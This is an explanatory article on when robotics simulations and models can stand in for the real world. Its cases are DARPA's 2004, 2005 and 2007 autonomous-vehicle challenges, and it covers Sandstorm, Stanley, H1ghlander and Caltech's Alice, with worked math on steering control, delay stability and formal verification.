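# Simulation and Reality in Robotics: When a Model Can Stand In for the World, with DARPA's Vehicle Challenges as Cases

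## What does it mean for a simulation to stand in for the real thing?

In robotics, a simulation calculates how a robot and its surroundings would behave. Engineers use one when testing the real machine would cost too much or put people at risk. The result is useful only if it also holds for the real machine, and sometimes it does not. In 2007 a team from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered a self-driving van named Alice in the Urban Challenge, a contest set up by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Alice had driven itself about 300 miles in testing. At the contest, it had to make a tight turn into traffic beside a concrete barrier. It got stuck at the corner, stuttering, even though each piece of software involved was straightforward on its own (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*).

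Alice drove those 300 miles on real ground, but they were also a stand-in, because the team took what happened on its practice roads as evidence of what would happen on DARPA's. A model, in this wide sense, is anything people study in place of the thing they want to learn about. It can be an equation, a program, a toy-sized car or a fenced-off street. The target is the real system, with its surroundings, that the model is meant to represent. A simulator is a program that computes how a model of the target changes over time. The software under test is usually a controller, which turns measurements into steering, braking or motor commands. Roboticists call a machine-learned controller a policy.

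*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in terms of two functions. Both depend on the state of the world, which includes where the robot is, how fast it is moving and how wet the road is. The first function, T, gives the probability that the robot's action will lead from one state to another. The second, O, relates the state to what the robot's sensors observe. A simulator replaces the real T and O with approximations, so it can be wrong about how things move, how they look to the sensors, or both.

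Many authors use "reality gap" loosely for any mismatch between simulation and the world, including differences in how a robot behaves. Aljalbout and colleagues reserve it for the mismatch between the two environments and call the difference in how well one policy does in each the "performance gap". If J is the average score that a policy π earns, the performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. The survey's formula for the mismatch in motion averages over the situations that the real robot meets, so getting ice completely wrong in the simulator doesn't add to the mismatch if the robot never leaves a heated warehouse. A policy that tolerates errors can also do equally well in both environments even when they differ, which is why the survey holds that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary.

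The bars in that formula remove the direction of the error, which matters a good deal in practice. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulator more forgiving than reality produces false confidence because it misses failures that the real car will have. If the simulator is harsher than reality, it produces false alarms, and engineers spend their time repairing faults that the car does not have.

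### The three steps of using a model

*Models and Representation* (Hughes, 1997), by the philosopher of science R. I. G. Hughes, gives an account of modelling in physics that fits simulators well. It divides modelling into denotation, demonstration and interpretation. Elements of the model denote elements of the physical world. The model has an "internal dynamic" that lets its users demonstrate conclusions. Those conclusions are still about the model, so somebody has to interpret them before they amount to a prediction.

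One of his examples is a diagram Galileo used to work out how far a body travels when it starts from rest and its speed grows steadily. Galileo drew a line to represent time and, across it, lines to represent the speed at each moment. The speed lines fill a triangle whose base is the final speed. This triangle has the same area as a rectangle of the same height and half the width. If area denotes distance, the body travels as far as one that moves at half the final speed for the same time.

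The figure, turned upside down, gives the stopping distance of a van. If the van is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second squared, it stops after 2.2 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 6.7 metres per second, so it needs 15 metres. The general formula is d = v²/2a, where v denotes the van's speed when it starts braking and a denotes the deceleration its tyres can produce. The algebra is the demonstration, which a simulator would instead carry out in small steps, reducing the speed every hundredth of a second and moving the van forward accordingly. Both methods produce the number 15, which we must then interpret as 15 metres of road between a van and a stop line.

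That last act, reading back, means taking a result obtained in a model as a claim about the target. Most problems arise here. On loose gravel, the van's brakes might slow it by only 3 metres per second every second, and it would then need 30 metres to stop. The algebra is still correct, but the model's value for a is wrong for this van on this surface.

Suárez (2015), in *Scientific Representation, Denotation, and Fictional Entities*, finds the original version of Hughes's account lacking because scientists also represent things that do not exist, and proposes weakening its conditions on denotation and interpretation to accommodate such fictions. Robotics has a mild form of this problem. Many simulators compute the contact between a foot and a floor as if a spring and a damper sat between them, though there is no spring in the floor. The fiction does no harm as long as users draw conclusions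 only about the robot's motion and not about, say, the forces inside the sole. Hughes's three steps describe what people do with a model, but when they are entitled to take the third step is a separate and much-disputed question.

### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the checking of a model into verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program or design meets its specification, or that it computes its model correctly. Validation means checking that a model matches its target well enough for a stated use.

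The braking van needs both verification and validation. Suppose a programmer enters a speed of 30 miles per hour as "30" where the formula expects metres per second. The program returns a stopping distance of 75 metres instead of 15. Verification can catch this error without testing the van. Discovering that the van brakes half as hard on gravel is part of validation, and requires measuring its braking there. How closely the prediction must match the measurement depends on the use. An error of one metre is harmless if the van aims to stop five metres short of a line, but too large if it has to back up to a charging socket.

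Verification can cover every possible run of a formal model, meaning a mathematical description precise enough to prove statements about. An engineer can ask whether a van always stops before a line, and the answer is either yes or a counterexample, a run in which the van crosses it. No amount of test driving can cover every case. But Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state plainly that the guarantee applies to the model and not to the actual system. If the model assumes good braking, for example, the proof is of little use when the van is on gravel.

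Validation is harder to obtain, partly because it requires the measurements that simulation was meant to avoid. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examines five frameworks for judging whether a simulation model deserves trust. It reports that all five deal with single models, while carmakers combine many models, often from different suppliers, into one large simulation. Most validation methods need experimental data for comparison, and such data often do not exist for the combined simulation, particularly early in a design or where a supplier cannot share its tests. Good evidence for a brake model and a tyre model separately does not show that the two are accurate together. Alice's trouble at the corner also came from parts that worked separately.

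"Validation" can also mean, more broadly, establishing that a finished vehicle will behave as its makers want. Urmson, Baker and colleagues, who had just won the Urban Challenge with a car called Boss, used the word in this sense in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009) when they wrote that neither systems engineering nor automated software validation was yet adequate for vehicles this complex.

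### Kinds of stand-in

Stand-ins differ in how much of the world they include, and equations include the least. The braking formula uses two numbers and leaves out the driver, the weather and the other cars. Formal models also include little. A common method replaces the vehicle, which can be in infinitely many states, with a model that has finitely many, so that a computer can examine them all.

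A closed-loop simulation reproduces more of the real situation, most importantly how a robot's actions change what it senses next. If the simulated van swerves, its camera captures the road from a new angle, and a driver behind it may brake. Engineers call this "model in the loop" when the driving logic is a simplified model, and "software in the loop" when they connect the vehicle's actual software to the simulated world.

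Log replay feeds the software sensor data that a real vehicle recorded earlier, so the weather, the sensor noise and the behavior of other drivers are all real. But the recording cannot react to the software. If the new software brakes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the next image still shows the road from the recorded car's position, and from then on the data no longer match the software's actions. Replay therefore represents the world more accurately than closed-loop simulation does, but only closed-loop simulation responds to what the software does. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite experiments in which tests on fixed inputs and tests in a closed loop gave different results about which inputs make a driving system fail.

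The next possibility is to connect real hardware to a simulated world. This may be a single control computer on a bench, receiving made-up signals, or an entire car. In one such set-up, Sim-on-Wheels, a real car with real sensors drives on a real road among traffic that exists only in software. The usual labels, "hardware in the loop" and "vehicle in the loop", do not settle which parts are real, so Lambertenghi and colleagues record this separately for six of them:

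- the road and the weather
- the other road users
- the sensing
- the estimate of the vehicle's own position
- the steering, brakes and motion of the vehicle
- the computer and its driving software

Nearly everything on a closed test course is physical, but the course is still a model because someone chose what would happen on it. DARPA used such courses to select the entrants for its races. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), eight teams completed a qualifying course of about 1.4 miles with obstacles like those expected in the desert. In the race, the best vehicle covered 7.4 of 142 miles. The 2005 course was 2.5 miles long and included a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite positioning. DARPA (2006) told Congress that results on this course and in the race were "highly correlated", without giving a figure. That may well be right, but 23 teams completed at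 least one run of the course and only five finished the race. A short course can separate good vehicles from bad ones without reliably predicting whether any of them will last 132 miles.

A self-driving vehicle also carries its own model, a map and list of obstacles that it keeps while it runs and uses to steer. Boss's model contained a road network, a grid of fixed obstacles, and, for each moving vehicle, a series of rectangles marking its predicted positions over the next few seconds. The same three steps apply, but the vehicle's software does the reading back many times a second, without an engineer to check the result.

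### Three uses, three standards

How accurate a simulator must be depends on its purpose, and finding faults requires the least accuracy. Even a crude simulator is useful if it makes the software crash, because an engineer can check whether the fault is real by reading the code or repeating the situation on the vehicle, although checking false alarms takes time. A run without failures is much weaker evidence that the software has no faults, because some faults appear only under a rare combination of conditions that the simulator may never produce or may be unable to produce.

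Training a controller is more demanding in one respect, because the training program is likely to exploit any error in the physics that raises the score. It tries many variations of a policy and keeps what scores well, and modern simulators help by running thousands of robots at once. Suppose that a simulated foot sinks slightly into the floor and the simulator then pushes it out too hard. A walking policy can come to depend on this extra push and will fall over on a floor that does not provide it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such policies may score very well in simulation and be dangerous to people nearby when they run on a real robot. Training is less demanding in another respect, because the simulated score does not have to be right as long as the policy then works on the real robot. The same survey reports that drones trained to race with the help of simulation have beaten human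 champions.

Predicting performance is the hardest of these uses because the predicted number has to be right. If a simulated van fails at 2 turns in 1,000, an accurate prediction means the real van also fails at about 2, rather than 20. The simulated physics and sensors must be close enough to the real ones, and tight, wet and busy turns must come up about as often as they do on real streets. Comparing two controllers is easier, because an error that affects both equally won't change which one performs better.

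Research gives limited support to the assumption that a simulator that looks more real also predicts better. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the reality gap in automated driving, and only 61 measured more than one kind of agreement, such as how closely the images match and how closely the driving does. Most of these studies therefore cannot be used to check whether better images accompanied better predictions of the car's behaviour, let alone caused them.

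### The DARPA contests

DARPA's three vehicle contests are good cases for studying this question because the teams had to build and rehearse without knowing exactly what they would face. In 2005 they received the route two hours before the start. In 2007 they received the road map two days ahead but, according to DARPA, got the list of checkpoints only five minutes before each launch. The agency wanted to speed up work on driverless military vehicles after Congress set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

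| | Grand Challenge 2004 | Grand Challenge 2005 | Urban Challenge 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 March 2004 | 8 October 2005 | 3 November 2007 |
| Place | Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada | Desert around Primm, Nevada | Former George Air Force Base, Victorville, California |
| Task | 142 miles of desert in under 10 hours | 132 miles of desert in under 10 hours | 52 miles of streets, in traffic, under California's driving rules |
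| Starters | 13 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Winner | None | Stanley (Stanford) | Boss (Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing) |

Fifteen vehicles qualified in 2004. DARPA later reported that all of them attempted the route, but the official results list two as withdrawn before the start, and four more failed in the start area. In 2005 the fifth finisher, the truck TerraMax, spent the night in the desert and exceeded the ten-hour limit. Three of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 needed some human help on the way, according to Urmson and colleagues.

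## What did the desert races of 2004 and 2005 show about relying on a model?

Carnegie Mellon's Red Team was the favourite in 2004, and its leader, William "Red" Whittaker, thought its advantage was its maps, according to Popular Science's *DARPA’s Debacle in the Desert*. Over several months the team collected about 650 gigabytes of aerial images, elevation data and road maps covering some 50,000 square miles. Team members also drove many of the possible trails and recorded their positions by GPS. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) reports that the team spent about 1,000 hours correcting the road maps by hand before accepting that it could not map the whole region accurately enough to trust. The team decided instead to perfect the map of one narrow strip in the few hours between receiving DARPA's course and the start.

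DARPA's file listed 2,586 points, each with a speed limit and a width for the corridor that vehicles had to stay within. A planning program divided the corridor into one-metre squares and gave each a score based on how long the team's converted Humvee, Sandstorm, would take to cross it. Steep ground and ground far from the middle of the corridor scored higher. The program picked the path with the lowest total score, and 14 people then adjusted it against the images, section by section. The first version would have taken 13 hours, three more than the rules allowed, so the team raised the speeds and cut the safety margins. Sandstorm covered 7.4 miles of the route in the race, and Whittaker still regarded the route as perfect afterwards.

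### How the 2004 vehicles stopped

DARPA recorded where and how each vehicle's run ended. These six went furthest:

| Vehicle or team | Miles | How it stopped | Could a map of the route have shown the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandstorm (Red Team) | 7.4 | Left the road at a hairpin and got caught on a bank | The bend, yes; the vehicle's position error, no |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 | Ran into an embankment and stuck | The embankment, yes |
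| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | Could not get past a football-sized rock | Barely |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | Applied too little throttle for a steep hill | The slope, yes; the throttle needed, no |
| Caltech | 1.3 | Veered through a fence and could not get back | The fence, yes; the reason for veering, no |
| TerraMax | 1.2 | Backed away from bushes several times, then halted | The bushes, perhaps; the software's reaction, no |

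A map could have included most of this terrain, but in several cases the vehicle was also part of the problem. A map of a slope would not show how much throttle a particular pickup needs on it. It is less clear that a map could have included the rock. The Red Team's sharpest images had pixels 20 to 40 centimetres across, so a football-sized rock would have filled about one. Bruce Hall of Digital Auto Drive told Scientific American that the truck had come to a fork, headed for the middle, and then failed to apply enough throttle to get over the rock.

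Sandstorm's logs are more informative than these short descriptions because they record both what its sensors detected and what its software did next. Sandstorm hit three fence posts in its first 11 minutes. The laser scanner had detected all three, and the software had correctly marked them as obstacles. But the software shifted the path sideways where the current laser scan crossed it, which was not necessarily where the post stood, and the shift was too gentle to make a difference. This method works well enough on a trail with a bank or rough ground along each side, because the edge ahead is usually much like the edge beside the vehicle. Urmson and colleagues knew about the weakness but had assumed trails of that kind, and a lone post in a gateway didn't fit that assumption. Sandstorm pushed against the third post, which was reinforced, for almost two minutes before knocking it over.

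The prepared route caused the next collision, with a boulder 23 minutes into the run. The software could move the path only within limits set by that route, and at this spot the limits were one metre apart. The route ran about a metre to the left of the road's centre. Sandstorm's sensors had found the road, so it was driving along the right-hand edge of its permitted strip, as close to the road as it could get. Then the strip narrowed and forced it left into the boulder. The team concluded that Sandstorm would have avoided the rock if the limits had been looser. The route was not accurate to within half a metre, as limits that narrow required.

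At the hairpin where the run ended, the laser data were usable but a filter discarded them. The team had added the filter while the mount that aimed the laser was still unreliable, to reject scans pointing in odd directions. The prepared path changed angle abruptly at the bend, which triggered the filter, and the software switched to following GPS positions blindly. Errors in the measured position, the angular shape of the path and a steering method that tends to cut corners all pushed Sandstorm left, until it was 1.5 to 2 metres from the road's centre. Sandstorm was only about 2.25 metres wide, so an error that is small for a map of 50,000 square miles was enough to drop a wheel off the edge.

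Sandstorm had rolled over in a test ten days before the race, and its replacement laser scanner made 15 scans a second instead of the specified 50. Urmson and colleagues, who had the logs, found that the slower scanning appeared to play no part in any of the collisions. Popular Science had reported a different explanation soon after the race, saying the team agreed that Sandstorm's sensing had never fully recovered from the rollover. The account based on the logs is better because the posts and the boulder are visible in the data.

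DARPA's qualifying course could not have tested all of this, partly because Sandstorm ran different software there. To pass a test with a moving obstacle, the team wrote a module that stopped the vehicle when lasers in its bumper detected something close ahead in its path. They removed it for the race because it mistook gentle hills for obstacles.

### Preparing a route or sensing one

Carnegie Mellon kept its approach for 2005 and entered two vehicles, Sandstorm and a second Humvee named H1ghlander. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005), in *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, describe the preparation as detailing the path, setting speeds, using knowledge of the terrain and verifying the result. They held that robots could not yet make such a journey without this preparation. One reason, according to Urmson (2005) in *Navigation Regimes for Off-Road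 Autonomy*, is that a vehicle driving too fast to stop for the obstacles it detects needs some prior knowledge of the ground, such as a map.

Stanford's entry, a Volkswagen Touareg named Stanley, beat both Humvees with far less preparation. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that took DARPA's 2,935 points, smoothed the corners and calculated speeds for the bends in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Stanley received no other information about the course. During the race, five laser scanners on its roof measured the ground ahead, and the software built an onboard model from their readings and used it to steer. When nothing was in the way, Stanley moved towards the middle of the road, because rocks and fence posts are mostly at the sides.

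The team added a camera so that Stanley could drive faster. Its lasers detected obstacles out to about 22 metres, which was enough at 25 miles per hour, but the team estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35 miles per hour to complete the race in time. Assuming the same deceleration on gravel as before, 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 21 metres from 25 miles per hour and 41 metres from 35. The camera often covered 70 metres. The software learned the colour of ground that the lasers had just found to be drivable and searched the rest of the image for the same colour. If it found no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles per hour. Thrun and colleagues calculate that without the camera Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes instead of 6 hours and 54 minutes, and might have lost to Sandstorm.

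Stanley still depended heavily on DARPA's file. On 68.2% of the course, its speed came from DARPA's limits or from speeds calculated beforehand for the bends. On the remaining 31.8%, it slowed in response to its own measurements, most often on rough or steep ground. DARPA had already done much of the route planning for every team by supplying a corridor that generally followed a road.

At Beer Bottle Pass, the most difficult part of the course, the corridor matched the ground poorly. Stanley's laser map shows a bank of earth reaching well into the corridor from the left. Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the centre line there, and the team suspects that driving 66 centimetres further left would have been fatal in many places. Following the GPS points alone would therefore probably have ended Stanley's race. No one tested this in the pass, but Sandstorm's collision with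 the boulder the year before involved an error of about the same size.

Stanley's software coped better with such errors because it described every path by its sideways distance from the smoothed line. If the measured position was half a metre out, the software could shift the path by half a metre to bring the car back to the middle of the road. It could do this anywhere within DARPA's corridor, whereas the Red Team had confined Sandstorm to a much narrower strip it had chosen itself. Both Carnegie Mellon vehicles also got through Beer Bottle Pass, using prepared routes together with their sensors. The pass is therefore evidence against following a route blindly, but little evidence against preparing one.

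### A proof about steering

Once the software has chosen a path, the car still has to stay on it. For this the Stanford team used a steering rule simple enough to prove something about. Let x be the sideways distance from the middle of the front wheels to the nearest point on the path, and u the car's speed. Let ψ be the heading error, which is the angle between the direction the car is facing and the direction of the path. The rule sets the steering angle δ to

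δ = ψ + arctan(kx/u)

where k is the gain, a number that the engineers choose. The first term alone would set the front wheels parallel to the path, so a car half a metre off the path would stay half a metre off it. The second term turns the wheels further, towards the path, by an angle that grows with the error. At 10 metres per second and k = 1 per second, an error of one metre adds 5.7 degrees. At 2 metres per second it adds 27 degrees, because a slower car has to turn more sharply to close the gap in the same time.

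The proof assumes tyres that never slip, so the front wheels travel exactly where they point. The first term cancels the heading error, which leaves the wheels at an angle of arctan(kx/u) to the path. The car's speed towards the path is u times the sine of that angle, so the error changes at the rate

x′ = −u sin(arctan(kx/u)) = −kx / √(1 + (kx/u)²)

The second form comes from a right-angled triangle with sides kx and u. Since x′ always has the opposite sign to x, the error shrinks steadily and the car never overshoots the path. When kx is much smaller than u, the square root is close to 1 and the equation reduces to x′ = −kx. The solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−kt), so the error decays exponentially. With k = 1, an error of one metre falls to 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three.

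For a large error, the wheels point almost straight at the path and the car approaches it at nearly full speed. The error still converges to zero exponentially, though at a slower guaranteed rate. Because the error never grows, the square root never exceeds its starting value, c. At constant speed, the size of the error therefore stays at or below its starting size times e^(−kt/c).

The team also simulated the rule with a limit on how far the wheels can turn, at 10 and 40 metres per second, and the car returned to the path from every heading and from a wide range of distances. But Thrun and colleagues are clear that the basic rule neglects several features of the real car:

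- Commands take effect after a delay, and the delay varies.
- The steering column has inertia, so it cannot turn instantly.
- A faster car has more energy to dissipate when it swings about.
- Real tyres slip sideways in a bend.

To handle the delay, inertia and extra energy, they damped the difference between the commanded and measured steering angles and added a term that resists rapid turning of the car's body. To handle slip, they pointed the car's body slightly away from the path's direction in bends. The angle depended on curvature and speed, and they calculated it from a second model that included slipping tyres, then calibrated it by driving. This controller was stable in tests on surfaces from pavement to deep mud puddles, and in bends tight enough to make the tyres slip. The convergence proof covers only the basic rule, so the evidence for this final version came from driving.

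### What a delay does to the proof

Delay deserves a closer look because the proof puts no upper limit on k. In the model without delay, a larger gain always brings the car back sooner, so an engineer has every reason to raise it. Suppose instead that the car responds to the error as it was τ seconds ago. For small errors the equation becomes

x′(t) = −k·x(t−τ)

To find out when the error dies away, we try a solution of the form e^(λt), which requires λ = −ke^(−λτ). On the boundary between shrinking and growing swings, λ is purely imaginary, so we write it as iω. The real parts of the equation then give cos(ωτ) = 0, and the imaginary parts give ω = k sin(ωτ). The smallest delay that satisfies both has ω = k and kτ = π/2. The car is therefore stable only if kτ < π/2. The delay must be below 1.57 seconds when k = 1 per second, and below 0.157 seconds when k = 10 per second.

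The car keeps steering left to correct an error it has already corrected, so it crosses the path and then does the same on the other side. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car with k = 1 returns to the path smoothly, but a car with k = 10 weaves more and more widely until the error is too large for the small-error equation to apply.

A simulator that left out the delay would rank these two controllers in the wrong order, because the delay hardly affects one and ruins the other. The example is simplified, and Stanley's limits were different because damping changes the equation. Still, Stanley's controller sent 20 steering commands a second, so the interval between commands alone was 0.05 seconds, almost a third of the limit at k = 10.

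### 418 miles without a failure, then 17 stalls

The Stanford team measured Stanley's overall progress by the average distance between catastrophic failures, which required the safety driver to intervene. This distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005. The car drove the last 418 miles before DARPA's qualifying event without a failure, including one 200-mile run around a test course, though such a record is weaker statistical evidence than it sounds. Much of the driving was on the 2004 race course and in the desert near Phoenix, Arizona, on terrain the team expected to resemble that of the race. At the qualifying event, Stanley was the only vehicle to clear all 50 gates on every run.

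Phantom obstacles had been a common cause of the earlier failures. The lasers pointed at ground up to 30 metres away, so an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make a tall object appear on a flat road. An early version of the software marked 12.6% of the drivable ground in a set of test data as obstacles. The team noticed that the errors grew with the time between two readings of the same spot, so they changed the software to require a larger height difference before marking an obstacle when the readings were further apart in time. They tuned it on recordings of a person driving only over clear ground. The share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacles fell to 0.002%.

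This method depends on an accurate time for each laser reading. During the race, the laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, nearly all between miles 22 and 35. The stalls gave readings the wrong times, and phantom obstacles reappeared in the onboard model. Four of the stalls caused significant swerves. At mile 22.37 Stanley drove briefly on the bank beside the road, and elsewhere it swerved on an open lake bed with nothing in its way.

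The bank happened to be drivable, so the stalls only delayed Stanley. A safety driver might well have taken the wheel at that point, and the team would then have counted a catastrophic failure 22 miles into the race. The problem disappeared after mile 37.85 and recurred once, at mile 120.66, with no visible effect on the driving.

The qualifying event had already exposed another fault in the handling of sensor data. Stanley's radar had been highly effective in testing, but at the event the software connecting it to its computer repeatedly caused trouble and sometimes stalled the computer. The team decided the radar had become more of a risk than a help and raced without it.

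### H1ghlander's engine

H1ghlander started the 2005 race first and was pulling away from Stanley when, about two hours in, its engine began to lose power. On some climbs it apparently stopped, rolled backwards and tried again. The fault delayed it by more than 40 minutes. Stanley won by 11 minutes, with Sandstorm second and H1ghlander third. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later called its victory "a complete act of randomness". With a sound engine H1ghlander would probably have won, and the race might now be cited as evidence that a robot needs a carefully prepared route.

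The Red Team checked the fuel, the oil, the transmission fluid and the electrical system without finding the cause. In 2008 Koshzow, writing for a Carnegie Mellon magazine, still blamed a fuel line. Ackerman's *Carnegie Mellon Solves 12-Year-Old DARPA Grand Challenge Mystery* reports that team members found the answer by accident in 2017. They were cleaning H1ghlander for an anniversary display, with the engine running, when Spencer Spiker leaned his knee against a small box and the engine started to die. The box was an electronic filter between the engine's control unit and its fuel injectors. Touching it made the engine lose power, and pushing on it stopped the engine. If nobody touched it, the engine ran normally from a cold start.

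Many team members suspect that the filter was damaged in a crash on 19 September 2005, less than three weeks before the race. H1ghlander had just driven 140 miles by itself in a test when it ran up a slope, slid onto its side and flipped over. The team had it running again by 22 September, but any damage to the filter may have been impossible to find. If they are right, the truck started the race with a damaged filter, and the long test drives before the crash had only shown how it ran with an undamaged one.

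## Why did Caltech's van fail after 300 miles of testing?

Alice failed at the National Qualification Event, a set of driving tests held a few days before the Urban Challenge race on the same former air base, and never took part in the race itself. DARPA had invited 35 teams to the event. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) place the failure in the "third round" of the Urban Challenge, which a reader could take for the race. Wongpiromsarn (2010), a team member, is more exact in the thesis *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, reporting that Alice behaved dangerously in both of its attempts at Test Area A, where vehicles had to merge into traffic.

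The road in Test Area A formed a figure eight, and 10 to 12 cars with human drivers circled its outer loop. Alice started on the single-lane road in the middle. It had to stop completely at a T-junction, join the traffic, and then circle one half of the eight for 30 minutes, but it got stuck at the corner of a sharp left turn, in the middle of the junction, and almost caused a collision. Alice did better in the other tests, making only minor errors in Area B, which covered lane-keeping and parking. In Area C it handled the intersections and U-turns correctly but ran out of time. In the team's final report, *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, Burdick, duToit and colleagues attribute Alice's failure to qualify to the merging tests.

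### How the van got stuck

Five programs controlled Alice's driving, and each passed its results to the next. Mission Planner chose the roads, Traffic Planner applied the traffic rules, and Path Planner drew a path. Path Follower calculated the steering and acceleration that would keep the van on this path, and Gcdrive sent the commands to the hardware. Path Follower also had a safety function, reactive obstacle avoidance, which overrode the acceleration command and braked hard if the van was about to hit something or had strayed too far from its path.

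At the corner, these programs formed a loop:

1. Path Planner produced a path with a sharp left turn while Alice was moving slowly.
2. Gcdrive limited how fast the steering could turn, as it always did at low speed, to protect the steering mechanism.
3. The wheels did not turn far enough in time, so Alice ran wide of the path.
4. The safety function detected the deviation and braked.
5. Path Planner drew a new path from Alice's new position. The turn was now even sharper, and Alice was again moving slowly.

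Each of these rules makes sense by itself. Turning the wheels quickly while a heavy van is barely moving strains the steering. Path Planner guaranteed only that the path was free of obstacles, so a van that had left its path might well have been about to hit something. A van that has failed to follow its path needs a new one.

The braking made the turn harder. The team's later analysis represents the steering limit as a cap on the steering angle that rises in proportion to speed. In this model, a van that slows down when it runs wide in a bend, as a human driver would, runs even wider. One of the analysis's examples uses a wheelbase of 3.5 metres and a cap of 0.1 radians for every metre per second. A van with wheelbase L and steering angle φ drives in a circle of radius L/tan φ. At 4 metres per second the cap is 0.4 radians, so the tightest possible circle has a radius of 8 metres. That radius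 grows to 17 metres at 2 metres per second and 35 metres at 1 metre per second.

### Why testing missed the fault

The team had tested each component separately, against what Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the other components and the physical surroundings. The loop suggests some of these assumptions, all of which are true on most roads. Whoever tested the planner could assume that the van would follow any path that a van of its shape can drive. Those testing the safety function could naturally assume that braking never makes matters worse, and those testing Gcdrive that slow steering is harmless when the van is hardly moving.

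The fault lay in how Alice's components interacted, and it appeared only when a sharp turn, a low speed and a deviation large enough to trigger the brakes occurred together. Alice's 300 miles of driving and thousands of hours of simulation could in principle have exposed it. But mileage is a poor measure of testing for such a fault, because a mile of open road provides no evidence about tight turns from a standstill.

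The team could reproduce the failure in simulation once it knew what to look for. In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues simulated a sharp left turn along two paths. On one, the van turned smoothly and the run lasted 9.6 seconds. On the other, which broke the safety conditions described below, the van repeatedly strayed, braked and replanned, and the run lasted 25.7 seconds. A fairly simple simulator could therefore reproduce the stuttering if it included the steering limit, the brakes and the replanning, and was run on a suitable turn.

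More simulated runs would have improved the odds of finding the fault, but no finite number of ordinary runs can rule such faults out. Mitra and colleagues point out that a simulator records the van's state only at separate moments, so it can miss something that goes wrong between them. Numerical errors also build up and are hard to bound when the steering command changes in sudden steps. Simulink, a widely used simulation program, calculates only one outcome from each starting point, so an engineer who doesn't know when the brakes will come on has to run a separate simulation for each moment that might matter.

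### Describing every possible run

A year after the event, the team published *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2008), an analysis that covers all of a model's runs at once. In 2009 the team submitted a longer version with the two simulated turns to a journal, which published it in 2012. Both versions use a hybrid automaton, a model whose state can change smoothly and can also jump. Alice's position, heading and speed change smoothly. Its steering command jumps each time the controller updates it, and its path jumps when a new one arrives.

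The journal version includes a much smaller example, which we can picture as a slider on a rail. The slider starts between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, and a controller is meant to keep it near the 1-metre mark. The controller reads the slider's position every 0.1 seconds. If the slider is past the mark, the controller moves it back at 1 metre per second. Otherwise, the controller moves it forward at the same speed.

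The reachable set contains every state the system can get into from any permitted start. For the slider, it is the range from 0.9 to 1.1 metres. An invariant is any set that contains the whole reachable set. For this example, an automatic tool found the invariant from 0.8 to 1.2 metres. If a wall stands at 1.3 metres, either range proves that the slider never hits it.

Calculating a reachable set exactly is usually impossible for a system as complicated as a van, so engineers look for an inductive invariant instead. This is a set that contains all the starting states and that the system can't leave, whether by a jump or a smooth change. The slider, for example, can't pass the upper end of its range, 1.1 metres. If the last reading was above 1 metre, the slider is moving back. If the reading was 1 metre or less, the slider is moving forward but needs at least 0.1 seconds to reach 1.1 metres,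 and by then the controller has taken another reading. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

This argument requires only the direction of motion at the edge, the distance to the edge and a limit on speed, so there is no need to solve the equations of motion. If the slider is at least a distance c from an edge when the controller sends it toward that edge, and its speed is at most b, the time between updates must be at most c/b. With a reading every 0.3 seconds, the slider could travel from 1 metre to 1.3 metres and hit the wall.

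A limit on the van's distance from its path is not inductive by itself. If the limit is 2 metres and Alice is exactly 2 metres from the path and pointing away from it, the van will break the limit a moment later. The set must therefore also restrict the van's heading and, because of the steering limit, its speed.

The team also made its model open, meaning that it specifies how the van and its controller react to inputs but not what those inputs will be. A new path can arrive or the brakes can come on at any time. The analysis then works out which paths and braking are safe. In 2007 such requirements existed only as informal assumptions, but engineers using an open model have to write them down.

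### The equations of the van

Let x and y be the van's position, θ its heading, v its speed and a its acceleration. A prime means a rate of change. The model is

x′ = v cos θ

y′ = v sin θ

θ′ = (v/L) tan φ

v′ = a

The speed stays at zero if the van is stationary and a is negative, so braking can't make it roll backwards. The steering angle φ also has a limit, φ_max. The 2013 article prints this limit as max(φ, φ_max), which would keep the wheels turned by at least φ_max even on a straight road. The formula should use a minimum instead, since the thesis and the journal version cap the angle at φ_max in either direction.

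Now let e be the van's sideways distance from its path, positive on one side and negative on the other. Let ψ be the heading error, positive when the van is heading towards the side where e is positive. Then e′ = v sin ψ. The controller calculates the steering angle

φ = −k₁e − k₂ψ

where k₁ and k₂ are gains, and reduces it if its size exceeds βv. The constant β expresses the low-speed steering limit, and was 0.1 in the example with the circles.

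In slightly simplified form, the analysis uses a set of states that satisfy three inequalities:

|e| ≤ ε

|k₁e + k₂ψ| ≤ Φ

Φ/β ≤ v ≤ v_max

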